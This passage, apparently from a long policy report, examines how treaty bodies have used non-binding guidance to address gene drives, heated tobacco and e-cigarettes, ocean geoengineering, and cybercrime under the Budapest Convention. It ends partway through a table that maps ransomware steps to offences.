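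Both sides want developing countries to have better laboratories and regulators, but they disagree mainly about who should notice that a new kind of organism needs a new method of assessment. The gene drive guidance supports the precautionary side on this point, because the parties commissioned it after concluding that existing methods might not be enough. But the critics have no good answer on the harm caused by delay, and by 2024 the horizon-scanning process had produced a list of topics but no finished assessments that a health ministry could use.

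Scientific advisers to the Convention on Biological Diversity met in Nairobi in July and August 2026 to prepare the next conference. *CBD SBSTTA-28*, by Target Malaria, a project developing modified mosquitoes, describes continuing disagreement over precaution and horizon scanning. The draft decision the advisers sent on, the convention's *Synthetic biology* (2026), left open whether the conference would "adopt" the capacity-building action plan or "take note" of it. Brackets in UN drafts mark words that some governments have not accepted. Here they enclosed a phrase recognising the need for horizon scanning, as well as a new expert group and a cheaper option, a written synthesis.

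The conference met in Yerevan, Armenia, from 19 to 31 October 2026 and adopted decisions on synthetic biology and the risk assessment of modified organisms. The Convention on Biological Diversity's official announcement, *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026), mostly covers finance and the 2030 nature targets and gives only the subjects of these decisions. Even the strongest version of the draft would have been soft law by its own terms. Fully restoring horizon scanning would have required agreement from the governments that had let it lapse in Cali. The next conference is in Ecuador in 2028.

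### Are the rules getting weaker?

Tsioumani and Rabitz answer yes. They examined the decisions of the 2022 and 2024 conferences on three subjects, using a standard that political scientists proposed in 2000. Under this standard, international rules are more "legalised" the more they bind states, the more precise they are, and the more authority they give third parties to apply them. They compared the results with the period up to 2010, when governments concluded three binding protocols on biotechnology and genetic resources.

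One subject was digital sequence information, meaning genetic data taken from plants, animals and microbes. A company that can work from the data no longer needs a physical sample, and so can avoid sharing its profits with the country the sample came from. The 2022 conference agreed to create a fund to solve this, and the 2024 conference named it the Cali Fund and suggested that larger companies in sectors such as pharmaceuticals pay 1% of profits or 0.1% of revenue. These rates are indicative, and governments are only "invited" to encourage companies to pay. The other two subjects were risk assessment and synthetic biology. On risk assessment, the paper describes a narrow text that the parties welcomed but did not adopt. On synthetic biology, it concludes that the 2024 conference "gutted" the scanning process.

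The paper attributes the change mainly to economics. In the 1990s most developing countries had little biotechnology of their own and feared becoming a market for foreign products, while the EU wanted other countries to adopt strict rules like its own. Since then Brazil, China and India have built large industries, the African Union has become interested in genome editing, and the EU has moved towards deregulating some edited crops. Environmental movements have shifted their attention to climate change, and only a handful of organisations still lobby for precaution under the convention.

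They also consider the more hopeful explanation that soft rules are a first step towards binding ones. Voluntary guidelines adopted in 2002 on sharing benefits did lead to the binding Nagoya Protocol in 2010. They reject this explanation for the recent decisions because the wording has become vaguer and the agenda narrower while the technology has advanced faster.

The study's evidence is strongest on synthetic biology, where the parties had a procedure and then removed most of it. What happened to the earlier risk guidance, which the study does not dwell on, supports the same conclusion. Both are cases of drift by revision. The evidence is weaker on sequence data and gene drives, where there was no earlier rule to dilute and the recent decisions made modest additions. The study also covers only two conferences and openly favours a stronger role for the convention. The dates show more clearly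 how long the parties now take to produce even voluntary texts, and that none of these texts has yet led to a new binding rule under the convention.

| Technology | First on the agenda | First guidance | Binding rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetically modified crops and other organisms | 1992 | 2010 | 2003 |
| Synthetic biology in general | 2012 | 2014, a call for precaution | None of its own |
| Digital sequence information | 2015 | 2024, indicative payment rates | None |
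| Gene drives | 2016 | 2024, voluntary | None beyond the 2000 protocol |
| Genome-edited plants | 2024 | None | Parties dispute whether the protocol applies |

### A compliance committee with little to enforce

The Cartagena Protocol has a Compliance Committee of fifteen members, who come from all the UN's regions and serve in a personal capacity. They review how governments carry out the protocol, partly from what each has posted in an online register, the Biosafety Clearing-House (IISD, 2015). The committee can advise a government and ask it for a plan to improve. Only the full meeting of the parties can go further, for example by issuing a caution.

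There is no known case in which this system has stopped or changed a release, and it could hardly do so, because the protocol mostly regulates procedure and leaves the decision to the government concerned. A government that carries out a poor assessment and publishes it has met most of its obligations. The consent rule also suits gene drives badly, because it applies to organisms deliberately shipped abroad, and a mosquito that flies across a border is an unintentional movement. In that case, the releasing country has to notify and consult neighbours that could suffer significant harm, but does not need their permission. A supplementary protocol on liability, in force since 2018, deals with repairing damage after it has happened.

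National governments, however, can stop a project quickly. In August 2025 Target Malaria released genetically modified mosquitoes, without a gene drive, in a village in Burkina Faso. Local groups had campaigned against the project, and later that month the government suspended all of Target Malaria's work in the country.

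## 2003 to 2026: Tobacco control guidelines and new nicotine products

The ozone treaty's technical panel takes many of its experts from industry, and companies developing autonomous ships put their requests directly to the IMO. The parties to the World Health Organization's Framework Convention on Tobacco Control (WHO FCTC) have instead tried to keep the companies they regulate out of the process.

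Governments began negotiating the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control (FCTC) in 1999 and adopted it in May 2003. It took effect in February 2005. The guidelines issued by its Conference of the Parties (COP) are not binding, but Gruszczynski and Melillo (2020) note in *The FCTC dilemma on heated tobacco products* that governments tend to follow them.

### What the 2008 guidelines allow

In 2001 WHO's member states, citing an expert review of the tobacco industry's internal documents, declared that tobacco companies had worked for years to subvert health policy. In November 2008 the COP adopted *Guidelines for implementation of Article 5.3* to expand on the WHO FCTC's brief clause on industry interference. The guidelines' first principle is that the industry's interests and those of public health are in "fundamental and irreconcilable conflict".

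Under the guidelines, governments should deal with tobacco companies only as much as regulating them strictly requires, and in public where possible. A health ministry could, for example, ask a manufacturer at a public hearing how long it needs to reprint its packets. It should not let the manufacturer draft the packaging law, run a campaign against youth smoking or sit on an advisory committee. Governments should also refuse any voluntary code the industry offers in place of enforceable law. AI companies, by contrast, have largely written their own safety commitments.

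Under the guidelines, tobacco companies should regularly report their production, market share, revenue and marketing costs, as well as their lobbying, philanthropy and political donations. Governments should require lobbyists to register, penalise false information and give the public access to the data, except for trade secrets. Officials should refuse the industry's gifts and sell any direct interest in it.

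All of this is advice, which parties apply "to the extent possible" under national law, and each government handles its own enforcement. The guidelines call for periodic revision because the industry keeps changing its tactics, but in 2025 the convention's secretariat was still citing the 2008 text. The guidelines also raised the possibility of a protocol on industry interference, but the parties have not adopted one.

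### Who can attend the conferences

Under the guidelines, governments should keep tobacco company employees, including staff of state-owned companies, off their delegations. In 2016 the COP discussed screening delegates and requiring declarations of interest, but could not agree. The COP's elected officers, known as the Bureau, then proposed a compromise in WHO FCTC's *Maximizing transparency of delegations from Parties and observers* (2018), which would make declarations compulsory for non-governmental organisations (NGOs) and voluntary for governments. Corporate Accountability's *Safeguard public health from Big Tobacco* (2021), a campaign group's summary, reports that under the decision the COP adopted, each government states that it has observed Article 5.3, either on the form provided or in its own format.

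Since 2018 the COP has had written criteria for refusing observer status to NGOs. They exclude any NGO that works in only one country, has taken tobacco industry money or has ties to the industry. In 2025 eight NGOs applied, and the Bureau recommended rejecting seven without stating which criteria each had failed (WHO FCTC's *Applications for the status of observer to the Conference of the Parties* (2025)). The checks now cover e-cigarette interests as well as tobacco.

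### Is it a tobacco product?

The convention defines a tobacco product as one that contains tobacco leaf and that its maker intends for "smoking, sucking, chewing or snuffing". An early draft listed 14 kinds of product, but the negotiators preferred a general definition that would not leave any out. Gruszczynski and Melillo think the negotiators probably never discussed future products.

E-cigarettes became a mass-market product around 2010. They heat a liquid that usually contains nicotine but no tobacco leaf, so it is doubtful that they meet the first condition in the treaty's definition of tobacco products, which is that they be made at least partly from leaf. Heated tobacco products, which companies began to sell widely in 2014, warm a stick of processed tobacco, usually to 240–350°C. They contain leaf, but manufacturers argue that nobody smokes them because nothing burns. Gruszczynski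 and Melillo reply that the vapour contains tar and carbon monoxide, that "smoking" can have a broader meaning, and that drawing on the stick would in any case count as sucking, which the definition also covers.

The COP addressed e-cigarettes first. In 2014 and 2016 it invited parties to consider banning or regulating them, to prevent unproven health claims and to protect policy from commercial interests. It did not classify them as tobacco products. But Article 5.2(b) of the convention requires policies to prevent and reduce "nicotine addiction". However, the COP has never specifically considered how parties should carry out that duty, and its reporting form has no question on it, according to WHO FCTC's *Implementation of measures to prevent and reduce tobacco consumption* (2025). Gruszczynski and Melillo think Article 5.2(b) is vague enough to justify anything from banning heated tobacco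 to actively promoting it as a substitute for cigarettes.

The COP settled the status of heated tobacco faster, at its October 2018 conference. Beforehand, WHO and the main NGO network thought the convention plainly applied and no decision was necessary. But Italy and other EU countries were taxing heated tobacco more lightly than cigarettes, and the EU proposed a text that only "recommended" applying the convention's measures to it. Other parties feared that this would weaken their existing duties, so they rewrote the draft during the meeting. The final decision recognises that heated tobacco products "are tobacco products" and therefore come under the convention (quoted in WHO, 2023). Because the parties agreed to it by consensus, it probably counts as a subsequent agreement on the treaty's meaning.

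The decision was much weaker on the heater, for which the COP asked parties only to consider applying the measures "where appropriate". A heater contains no tobacco, so a company that sells it separately can argue that advertising bans do not apply, and companies have promoted heaters with posters and in stylish shops. Gruszczynski and Melillo suspect delegates feared appearing to amend the treaty without ratification. They propose treating the heater and stick as a single product. The COP had already left a similar gap for waterpipes, where a customer chooses an ornate pipe before seeing any health warning on the tobacco.

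### The split over harm reduction

Harm reduction means lowering the damage from a habit without requiring people to give it up, for instance by moving smokers to products that don't burn tobacco. The convention's definition of tobacco control includes harm reduction strategies. Opponents distrust the companies that now promote the idea. GATC's *Unmasking the Appeal* (2026), by a network of NGOs that supports the convention, argues that the industry uses new products to reach a new generation and that many customers use them alongside cigarettes.

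At the Conference of the Parties (COP) in Panama in February 2024, Guatemala led a group including China, Russia and the Philippines that asked for more debate and research. Stawiska (2024), in *WHO FCTC Conference of Parties Adopts New Decision*, reports that the COP put off regulating the new products, apparently under heavy industry pressure. The COP did urge governments to monitor the products and their marketing.

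The next conference opened in Geneva on 17 November 2025. Twelve days earlier, the EU's ambassadors had failed to agree on common positions after some governments raised concerns about their freedom to set national policy (Council of the EU (2025)). Several parties had asked for a debate on nicotine addiction and harm reduction, and the Bureau combined their requests into one agenda item. Brazil proposed a decision encouraging further measures against nicotine addiction, and Saint Kitts and Nevis proposed a rival text friendlier to harm reduction. The parties debated for many hours without reaching consensus, and the COP deferred the question to its 2027 conference in Yerevan (Sassmannshausen (2025), *'Unprecedented Levels of Industry Interference' Stalls Decisions on New Tobacco Products*). The parties also failed to agree on rules about the contents of tobacco products.

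WHO FCTC's *Decisions* (2025) lists 14 decisions from the session, including some on liability, environmental harm and funding. PAHO's *Global tobacco control conference concludes with decisions on environment and liability* (2025) reports that one of them calls for a ban on the use and sale of tobacco, e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches on all UN premises.

As of 2023 the COP had never used its fallback vote, according to GSTHR, a project that argues for harm reduction. A few governments can therefore hold up a text indefinitely. As a result, the COP's advice on e-cigarettes has changed little since 2014, even though sales have soared.

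| Subject | First concern | First guidance | Binding rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry interference | 2001 | 2008 | 2005, in general terms |
| E-cigarettes | 2010 | 2014 | None of their own |
| Heated tobacco | 2016 | 2018 | 2005, as the parties interpreted it in 2018 |

### Does exclusion narrow the evidence?

Harm reduction campaigners say that the COP hears only one side. INNCO, a network that advocates harm reduction, was refused observer status in 2018, according to Tobacco Tactics' *History of Interference by the Tobacco Industry and its Allies*, from a University of Bath research group that monitors the industry. Rossel's *Let in the light*, a tobacco trade magazine article written before the 2016 conference, reports that the previous two took place without the public or the media.

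*"Ugly" COP11 Attacks THR, But Nations Avert Worst Damage*, an article in the pro-harm-reduction magazine Filter, gives New Zealand as its main example of what the COP is ignoring. Smoking there fell from 16.4% to 6.8% in just over a decade while the government supported switching to vapes. In Geneva, GATC gave the country its satirical "Dirty Ashtray" award. Critics also point to the COP's 2014 target of a 30% cut in tobacco use by 2025, which GSTHR says the world has missed by a considerable margin.

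Health groups reply that the industry can no longer be trusted and now works through others. Tobacco Tactics' *Interference around COP 11 & MOP 4* reports that Filter's publisher received $127,308 in 2024 from a foundation funded by the cigarette maker Philip Morris International. Filter points out that the philanthropist Michael Bloomberg funds GATC. The World Heart Federation told the Geneva conference that newer products have limited effectiveness for quitting "outside controlled settings", which leaves open the possibility that they work better in trials. New Zealand's figures do not settle the matter either, because they do not separate the effect of vaping from that of other policies.

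The evidence on heated tobacco is also thin. The US Food and Drug Administration found that users of one leading brand had lower exposure to carbon monoxide and formaldehyde than smokers. The European Respiratory Society pointed to 22 harmful or potentially harmful substances found at more than three times their level in cigarette smoke. Gruszczynski and Melillo add that the industry funded most of the available studies and that the long-term risk is still unknown because diseases such as cancer develop slowly.

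Keeping tobacco companies out seems justified, given their record, and governments can still read their studies and question them at public hearings. The case for excluding consumer groups that take no industry money is weaker. On paper, the 2018 criteria exclude groups for their funding, ties or national scope, not their opinions. But the COP's rules also require an NGO's aims to fit the "spirit, purpose and principles" of the convention, so the COP could still turn away a group it disagrees with. The critics also have a point about the 2025 agenda item, whose title referred to the industry's "narrative on 'harm reduction'". The title treated the question of whether these products help smokers as an industry tactic, though it is partly a scientific question. Governments still heard the argument for harm reduction despite the exclusions, because some of them made it themselves in Panama and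 Geneva.

### Did the treaty reduce smoking?

The convention is one of the few treaties whose effects researchers have tried to measure. *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* (Hoffman, Poirier and colleagues, BMJ, 2019) used figures on cigarette consumption from 1970 to 2015 in 71 countries, which account for over 95% of the world total. Because nearly every state has joined the convention, there was no good control group, so the researchers estimated in two ways what would have happened without it.

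The first method, an interrupted time series, fits a trend to the yearly change in cigarettes smoked per adult and tests whether that trend shifts after the treaty's adoption in 2003. In the fitted trend, consumption was rising by about 22 cigarettes per adult a year in the early 1970s. This yearly change fell by about 1.7 cigarettes each year, so consumption peaked in the mid-1980s and was falling by roughly 30 a year by 2003. If the treaty had worked as hoped, the fall would have become steeper. The estimates pointed, if anything, to a slower fall, but the change was not statistically significant.

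The second method predicts each country's consumption from its economy, political system, tobacco industry and level of development, using the relationships that held before 2003. By 2008 adults worldwide were smoking about 150 more cigarettes a year than predicted. This was not a clear change either, because the gap would have had to exceed 364 to fall outside the model's 95% range. The results were similar when China was excluded, and when the time series started in 1999, when negotiations began, or in the year the treaty took effect in each country.

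The global average combined opposite results. By 2013, adults in high-income countries were smoking over 1,000 fewer cigarettes a year than predicted, while those in low- and middle-income countries were smoking over 500 more. Hoffman and colleagues suggest this may be because incomes rose in poorer countries and companies moved their marketing there as rich countries tightened their rules. They caution that ten years may be too short to see the treaty's full effect and that their methods cannot prove causation.

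Paraje, Flores Muñoz and colleagues (2024), in *Reductions in smoking due to ratification of the Framework Convention*, reached a more favourable result by counting smokers instead of cigarettes. They compared smoking trends among people under 25 before and after ratification in 170 countries, excluding China. Ten years after ratification there were 24 million fewer young smokers than the earlier trends implied, a drop of 15.5%, though the margin of error ran from 0.4 million to 47.6 million. The improvement was largest in low-income countries, while in high-income countries the share of young people who smoked fell more slowly than before. This pattern is nearly the reverse of the BMJ result, perhaps partly because total consumption also depends on older smokers and on how much each person smokes.

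The evidence that the treaty sped up legislation is more consistent. Uang, Hiilamo and Glantz found in 2016 that countries adopted smoke-free laws faster after ratifying it. Gruszczynski and Melillo write that many poorer countries passed their first effective tobacco controls after joining, mostly by copying the treaty's requirements. *Impact of the WHO FCTC over the first decade* (Chung-Hall, Craig and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 128 studies of the policies the treaty promotes. Hoffman and colleagues accept that these policies work where governments fully implement them.

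A treaty can therefore lead to laws without much change in smoking if governments leave cigarettes cheap or do not enforce the laws. Paraje and colleagues found that in the 23 countries where tax's share of the cigarette price rose by at least ten percentage points, the share of young people who smoked ended up about 22% below the earlier trend. In countries with smaller increases or none, it was 7% below.

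Neither study separates the effect of the guidelines from that of the treaty itself. Even the basic data were hard to get. Hoffman and colleagues relied on national consumption figures that researchers had only recently compiled, and they argue that the treaty should have required governments to report those figures from the start.

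## 2007 to 2026: Ocean fertilization and marine geoengineering

In 2007 the parties to two treaties on dumping waste at sea had to respond to an industry that barely existed, whereas governments had known the tobacco industry for decades when they wrote the tobacco treaty. A few start-ups planned to scatter iron over the open ocean so that it would absorb more carbon dioxide, and to sell carbon credits for the amount absorbed.

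The London Convention of 1972 bans the dumping of some wastes and requires permits for others. Governments concluded the London Protocol in 1996 to replace it. The protocol, which took effect in 2006, bans all dumping except for a short list of wastes. The parties to the two treaties meet together every year at the IMO. The protocol has 55 parties, but the United States belongs only to the convention.

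Neither treaty mentioned iron. Both exclude from their definition of dumping the placement of matter in the sea for a purpose other than disposal, provided this is not contrary to the treaty's aims. The exception lets governments install research instruments or build artificial reefs. A company fertilizing the ocean would not be disposing of its iron either, so its plan was legal unless it was contrary to those aims, and nobody had said whether it was.

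### The commercial plans of 2007

Large parts of the ocean have plenty of nutrients but very little iron. Adding iron there makes plankton bloom and take up carbon dioxide as they grow. If the plankton die and sink into deep water, the carbon stays there for centuries, but if small animals eat them near the surface, most of it soon returns to the air. Scientists ran thirteen iron experiments between 1993 and 2009. Nearly all produced a bloom, but few showed much carbon reaching deep water.

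Planktos, a Californian company run by Russ George, planned to spread up to 100 tonnes of iron over about 10,000 square kilometres of the Pacific west of the Galápagos Islands. When the US Environmental Protection Agency warned that it might need a dumping permit, the company said it would use a ship that did not fly the American flag. The US government then reported the plan to the treaties' scientific advisers. In June 2007 they issued a statement of concern that too little was known to justify large-scale operations, and the parties endorsed it in November.

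Ecuador's government objected too, as did Greenpeace and ETC Group, which later campaigned against gene drives. Planktos ran short of money and shelved the project in February 2008, blaming its critics. By then the parties had asked governments to be very careful but had not adopted any rule.

### What counts as legitimate research

In October 2008, sixteen months after the scientists' statement, the parties to both treaties resolved that ocean fertilization fell within the treaties' scope and that governments should not allow it except for "legitimate scientific research". Such research would count as placement for a purpose other than disposal, which the treaties do not treat as dumping. Any other fertilization would be contrary to the treaties' aims and so could not use this exception. The resolution is not binding, but it reads like an interpretation of "dumping", and because the parties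 adopted it by consensus, it probably carries some weight as a subsequent agreement.

The resolution did not explain how to recognise legitimate research. In January 2009 German and Indian scientists sailed for the Southern Ocean to add several tonnes of iron to a patch of about 300 square kilometres. Germany's environment ministry objected, and with the ship already at sea, the research ministry suspended the experiment pending outside review, then let it proceed. Small crustaceans ate much of the resulting algal bloom, and little carbon sank.

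In 2010 the parties adopted an assessment framework to settle such questions beforehand. It applies to experiments of any size. A government that receives a proposal uses the framework roughly as follows.

1. It checks that the activity is ocean fertilization and is real science. The proposal must address a question that adds to knowledge, go through peer review and include a commitment to publish. Economic interests must not influence the design, and nobody should profit directly from the experiment.
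2. It assesses the environmental risk, including where the iron would drift, which species live there, and whether the bloom could use up oxygen or favour toxic algae.
3. It decides whether to allow the experiment and on what conditions, after consulting other countries that might be affected.
4. It requires monitoring, and uses the results to judge later proposals.

Planktos would have failed at the first step because it planned to sell credits from its trial. A university team with a public grant could pass, though it might need years of preparation.

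### The release off Canada

In July 2012 a chartered fishing boat spread about 100 tonnes of iron sulphate in the Pacific, roughly 300 kilometres west of the Haida Gwaii islands of British Columbia. This was several times more than any scientific experiment had used. The Haida village of Old Massett had set up a company to run the project, which was meant to feed young salmon and earn carbon credits. The project's chief scientist was Russ George.

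Other governments learned of the release from the press that October, after ETC Group had investigated it. The company said federal agencies had known about the plan, while Canada's environment minister said his department had not approved it. Canada was a party to the protocol, and its law already required a permit for disposal at sea. Investigators searched the company's offices in 2013, but no prosecution is known to have followed. The parties to the London treaties expressed grave concern.

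The aim of increasing salmon made no difference under the treaties, because the parties define ocean fertilization by its "principal intention of stimulating primary productivity", meaning plant growth, whatever the growth is for. The rule was clear enough, but it was not properly applied.

### The 2013 amendment and its list

Australia, Nigeria and South Korea proposed putting the rule into the protocol itself, and the parties adopted their amendment on 18 October 2013. The London Protocol's *2013 Amendment to the 1996 Protocol* (2013) defines marine geoengineering as deliberate intervention in the marine environment to manipulate natural processes, where this could do harm. The definition names no technology. A new Article 6bis forbids governments to allow any technique listed in Annex 4 unless the listing provides for permits. Ocean fertilization is the only technique listed so far, and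 it can get a permit only as legitimate research.

IMO's *Marine geoengineering*, an overview on the agency's website, calls Annex 4 a "positive list" of authorised methods, but under the treaty article the new ban applies only to techniques on the list. Unlisted techniques are still subject to the old argument about whether placing something in the sea is contrary to the protocol's aims. Each new technique therefore needs its own listing, as each new nerve agent does under the chemical weapons schedules, but the protocol has no general ban as clear as the one on chemical weapons to cover what the list omits.

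Another annex contains the general tests for permits, which closely follow the 2010 framework. That framework remains the specific one for fertilization. If there is not enough information to determine a project's likely effects, the government must not consider it further. This rule is stricter than the precaution that the biodiversity conference later urged for gene drives. Governments should also seek consent from all countries with jurisdiction or interests in the affected area, which could be many countries for a project in the open Pacific.

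The article is narrower than the definition. It covers only matter placed in the sea from ships, aircraft, platforms and other structures "at sea". Planetary Technologies, a Canadian company, adds an alkaline mineral to Halifax Harbour through the cooling-water outfall of a power station on land, so that the water can hold more carbon dioxide. If the parties listed this technique, the amendment could cover adding the mineral from a boat, but it would not cover adding it through the outfall.

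### Why the amendment is not in force

An amendment to the protocol's articles takes effect only after two-thirds of the parties (37 of 55) have formally accepted it, and only for those that accept. Dixon (2025), in *London Convention and London Protocol Annual Meeting LC47/LP20 meeting 2025*, counted nine parties that had accepted the geoengineering amendment: Australia, Croatia, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom. OSPAR (2026), the commission that protects the north-east Atlantic, still described it as not in force.

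Three of the nine acceptances came in the year before Dixon's count. At that pace, the amendment would take effect around 2035. The threshold also rises as more governments join the protocol, as it did for the shipping amendments of the 1960s. A fifty-sixth party would raise it to 38. In 2025 the parties drew up a plan to win more ratifications of both the protocol and the amendment, but every government that joins the protocol without accepting the amendment makes it slightly harder for the amendment to take effect.

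Scientific or technical changes to the protocol's annexes are much easier to make than changes to its articles. Under a form of tacit acceptance, they bind each party after 100 days unless it declares that it cannot accept them. The parties used this route in 2006 to allow the storage of carbon dioxide under the seabed. Two later changes amended the articles, so they could not use it.

| Change to the protocol | Adopted | Route | Position in November 2025 |
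|---|---|---|---|
| Storing carbon dioxide under the seabed | 2006 | Annex | In force since February 2007 |
| Exporting carbon dioxide for storage | 2009 | Article | 15 of 37 acceptances; 12 parties had declared provisional application |
| Regulating marine geoengineering | 2013 | Articles and new annexes | 9 of 37 acceptances |

Governments that favour the amendment already follow the 2008 resolution, and when the parties adopted the amendment they reaffirmed that the 2008 and 2010 resolutions would apply until it entered into force. This interim arrangement probably works well enough that governments feel little pressure to bring the amendment into force.

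### Four more techniques

Interest in the ocean revived once governments and companies began to set net-zero targets. In 2019 GESAMP, a group of marine scientists that advises UN bodies, reviewed 27 techniques and called for international governance to develop quickly. In 2022 the parties chose four for closer study, which IMO later described in slightly different terms:

- adding alkaline material to seawater, so that it absorbs more carbon dioxide;
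- growing or collecting seaweed, crop waste or other biomass and sinking it;
- spraying sea salt into low clouds so that they reflect more sunlight;
- making the sea surface more reflective, for example with tiny bubbles or floating particles.

In October 2023 the parties stated that all four techniques could cause widespread, long-lasting or severe harm, and that governments should defer any use other than legitimate research, according to IMO. They also asked governments to assess research proposals with the framework from the 2013 amendment. That amendment never took effect, but the parties were now extending its rules, as advice, to techniques it did not list.

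Earlier in 2023, Running Tide, an American company, had sunk about 20,000 tonnes of treated wood chips off Iceland, a party to the protocol. It had a research licence from the Icelandic government and sold carbon credits from the work, but closed the next year for lack of buyers. Whether a project like this is research depends largely on the ban on direct financial gain. The 2013 text allows payment for services and later income from patents, but does not mention carbon credits. A strict reading would end most private trials, because companies expect to fund them by selling credits, while a loose reading would let companies classify their early commercial work as research.

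The next proposal was to add the four techniques to the list. A legal working group produced a draft resolution for the October 2024 meeting, recorded in the London Convention and London Protocol's *Progress report from the Legal Intersessional Correspondence Group on Marine Geoengineering* (2024). Five days before the meeting, Ocean Visions, an American non-profit that supports research on ocean-based climate measures, urged governments to take no action on the resolution. Its *Statement on Proposed Marine Geoengineering Resolution* (2024) argued that listing would directly harm the field. The parties issued another statement instead of adopting the resolution. Dixon also reports a legal obstacle, a continuing debate about whether the parties can amend an amendment that is not yet in force.

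In October 2025 the parties gave their working groups tasks for the following year, listed in the London Convention and London Protocol's *Statement on Marine Geoengineering*. The groups were to try again at a resolution on how the treaties apply, refine the definitions of the four techniques, and work out how governments should use new assessment frameworks for alkalinity, biomass and reflective surfaces. They were also to find options for listing the techniques and agree on what the ban on financial gain means. The parties scheduled their next meeting for 5 to 9 October 2026.

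By then, interest in iron fertilization had also returned. In *New International Coalition Sets Principles For Responsible Iron-Based mCDR Research*, Ranevska (2026) reported in September that a new coalition aimed to write principles for responsible iron fertilization research. As with the trial rules for autonomous ships, people who want to use the technology are helping to decide what responsible use means.

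### How carbon dioxide exporters got round the same problem

Article 6 of the London Protocol bans the export of waste for dumping at sea, which stops rich countries from sending theirs to countries with weaker rules. The ban also stopped countries without suitable rock formations from shipping captured carbon dioxide to countries that had them. The parties adopted an exception in 2009, but a decade later far fewer than the required two-thirds of them had accepted it.

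The law of treaties lets states apply a treaty provisionally before it enters into force if the negotiating states agree. Norway, with support from the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, proposed doing so for the export amendment, and the parties approved the proposal by resolution in 2019. A government that wants to use the exception deposits a declaration with the IMO. It also agrees with the other country on who issues permits and who is responsible for what, and notifies the IMO of the agreement.

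Twelve governments had made declarations by November 2025, and Dixon counted ten bilateral agreements, many of them with Norway. Norway's Northern Lights project began storing carbon dioxide under the North Sea that year. *From barrier to enabler*, by the Zero Emissions Platform, a European group that promotes carbon capture, credits the 2019 resolution with breaking the deadlock. It adds that the German parliament approved both the amendment and the resolution in March 2026.

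The parties could also apply the 2013 amendment provisionally, but this would achieve less than it does for the export amendment. The export amendment lifts a ban, so only the two governments that want to trade carbon dioxide need to act. The geoengineering amendment imposes a ban, and the governments willing to apply it early are mostly those that would have refused commercial projects anyway. A company could take its ship to a country that had not declared provisional application, much as Planktos proposed to do in 2007. Provisional application would still give the willing states a common permit system and perhaps let them settle the argument about listing.

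### Did the soft rules work?

Supporters of the resolutions can point out that commercial iron fertilization has hardly happened. The parties had a rule within sixteen months of the first warning, and the only large release since then led them to draft a binding one within fifteen months of it. The resolutions also apply to parties to the 1972 convention, including the United States, which the amendment could not bind. In August 2025 American researchers released more than 60,000 litres of sodium hydroxide in the Gulf of Maine to test alkalinity enhancement. The Environmental Protection Agency had permitted the release under the domestic law that implements the convention.

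It is hard to tell how much of this was due to the resolutions. Planktos collapsed before any were adopted. The experiments had suggested that adding iron was a poor way to store carbon, and the main carbon markets did not accept credits from it. The rules may have held back scientists more than companies, since researchers ran thirteen iron experiments in sixteen years and then none in the following decade. Public hostility and a lack of funding probably contributed to that too.

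Critics think the soft rules left the companies largely unsupervised. Dixon, whose organisation promotes carbon capture and storage and has no obvious reason to exaggerate, reports that many governments and observers at the 2025 meeting were worried about the number of private projects seeking carbon credits, some without permits or any commitment to share their results. Friends of the Earth's *New Report Warns of Escalating Marine Geoengineering Experiments, Urges Upholding Precaution* (2025) described a growing number of proposals for trials in the open ocean. No international body licenses or inspects these projects. Each government decides whether a project counts as research, and may also want the jobs it would bring.

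The critics are right about the newer techniques, for which there was no agreed position until 2023, after trials had begun. But ratification would fix less than they suggest. The amendment leaves permits to the same national authorities and creates no inspectors. Canada already had a binding permit law in 2012, and it did not prevent the iron release. The amendment would add a legal duty to refuse projects that fail the tests, and other governments could invoke that duty in a dispute.

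Some campaigners now put more emphasis on a different soft rule, a 2010 decision in which the biodiversity convention's conference asked governments to ensure that no climate-related geoengineering takes place without effective global controls, apart from small-scale research. HOME Alliance (2026), a coalition that opposes geoengineering, calls this a de facto moratorium, and in November 2026 it urged governments to uphold it at the UN climate conference in Antalya, Turkey. It also wants them to keep credits for carbon dioxide removal out of the Paris Agreement's carbon markets. Excluding the credits would remove one of the main ways to earn money from adding minerals to the sea, though it would not prevent the practice itself.

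## 2012 to 2026: Cybercrime and human rights treaties applied to digital technology

The parties to the London treaties agreed on what "dumping" meant and then tried to write their reading into the treaty, but that attempt remains stalled. Two other kinds of treaty body keep old texts current almost entirely by interpretation. The committee of governments that supervises the Council of Europe's 2001 Budapest Convention on Cybercrime issues Guidance Notes. The convention had 81 parties in January 2026, according to a Council of Europe progress report. The UN human rights committees, whose members are independent experts elected by governments, issue General Comments and had adopted 172 by 2020.

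### When a phone counts as a computer

The Budapest Convention requires each party to criminalize acts such as breaking into a computer, and to give its police powers to collect electronic evidence. It defines a "computer system" as any device that processes data automatically by running a program. If that definition excluded smartphones, a country could comply with the treaty without making it a crime to hack one.

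The Cybercrime Convention Committee (T-CY) agreed at its first meeting, in March 2006, that phones counted as computer systems. It published a formal note on this only in December 2012, when it decided to start issuing Guidance Notes. The Council of Europe's *T-CY Guidance Notes* (2019) collects the early notes, and its *Guidance Notes* (2025) lists fourteen, on subjects from spam to election interference.

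Delegates adopt the notes in closed session. Under Council of Europe rules, they seek consensus and, if they cannot reach it, decide by two-thirds of the votes cast. The committee describes each note as the "common understanding of the Parties", a phrase close to the test for a subsequent agreement.

### Mapping ransomware onto the 2001 offences

Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand money to unlock them. The WannaCry attack of 2017 made it notorious, and in May 2022 Costa Rica declared a national emergency over attacks that had begun in April. Also in May, the committee decided to write a note on ransomware, and on 30 November it adopted the Council of Europe's *Aspects of ransomware covered by the Budapest Convention* (2022).

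The committee's method is to split the crime into steps and find the article that covers each one. Applied to a gang that attacks a hospital, it works roughly like this:

| What happens | Offence in the convention |
|---|---|
| A developer sells the gang the ransomware | Misuse of devices (Article 6) |
| The gang emails hospital staff, posing as a supplier | Computer-related forgery (Article 7), in some cases |
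| It enters the hospital's network | Illegal access (Article 2) |
| It captures passwords as they cross the network | Illegal interception (Article 3) |
| It encrypts patient records | Data interference (Article 4) |
| The appointment system stops working | System interference (Article 5) |
| The hospital loses money and the gang gains it | Computer-related fraud (Article 8) |
| An accomplice supplies a list of targets | Aiding or abetting (Article 11) |

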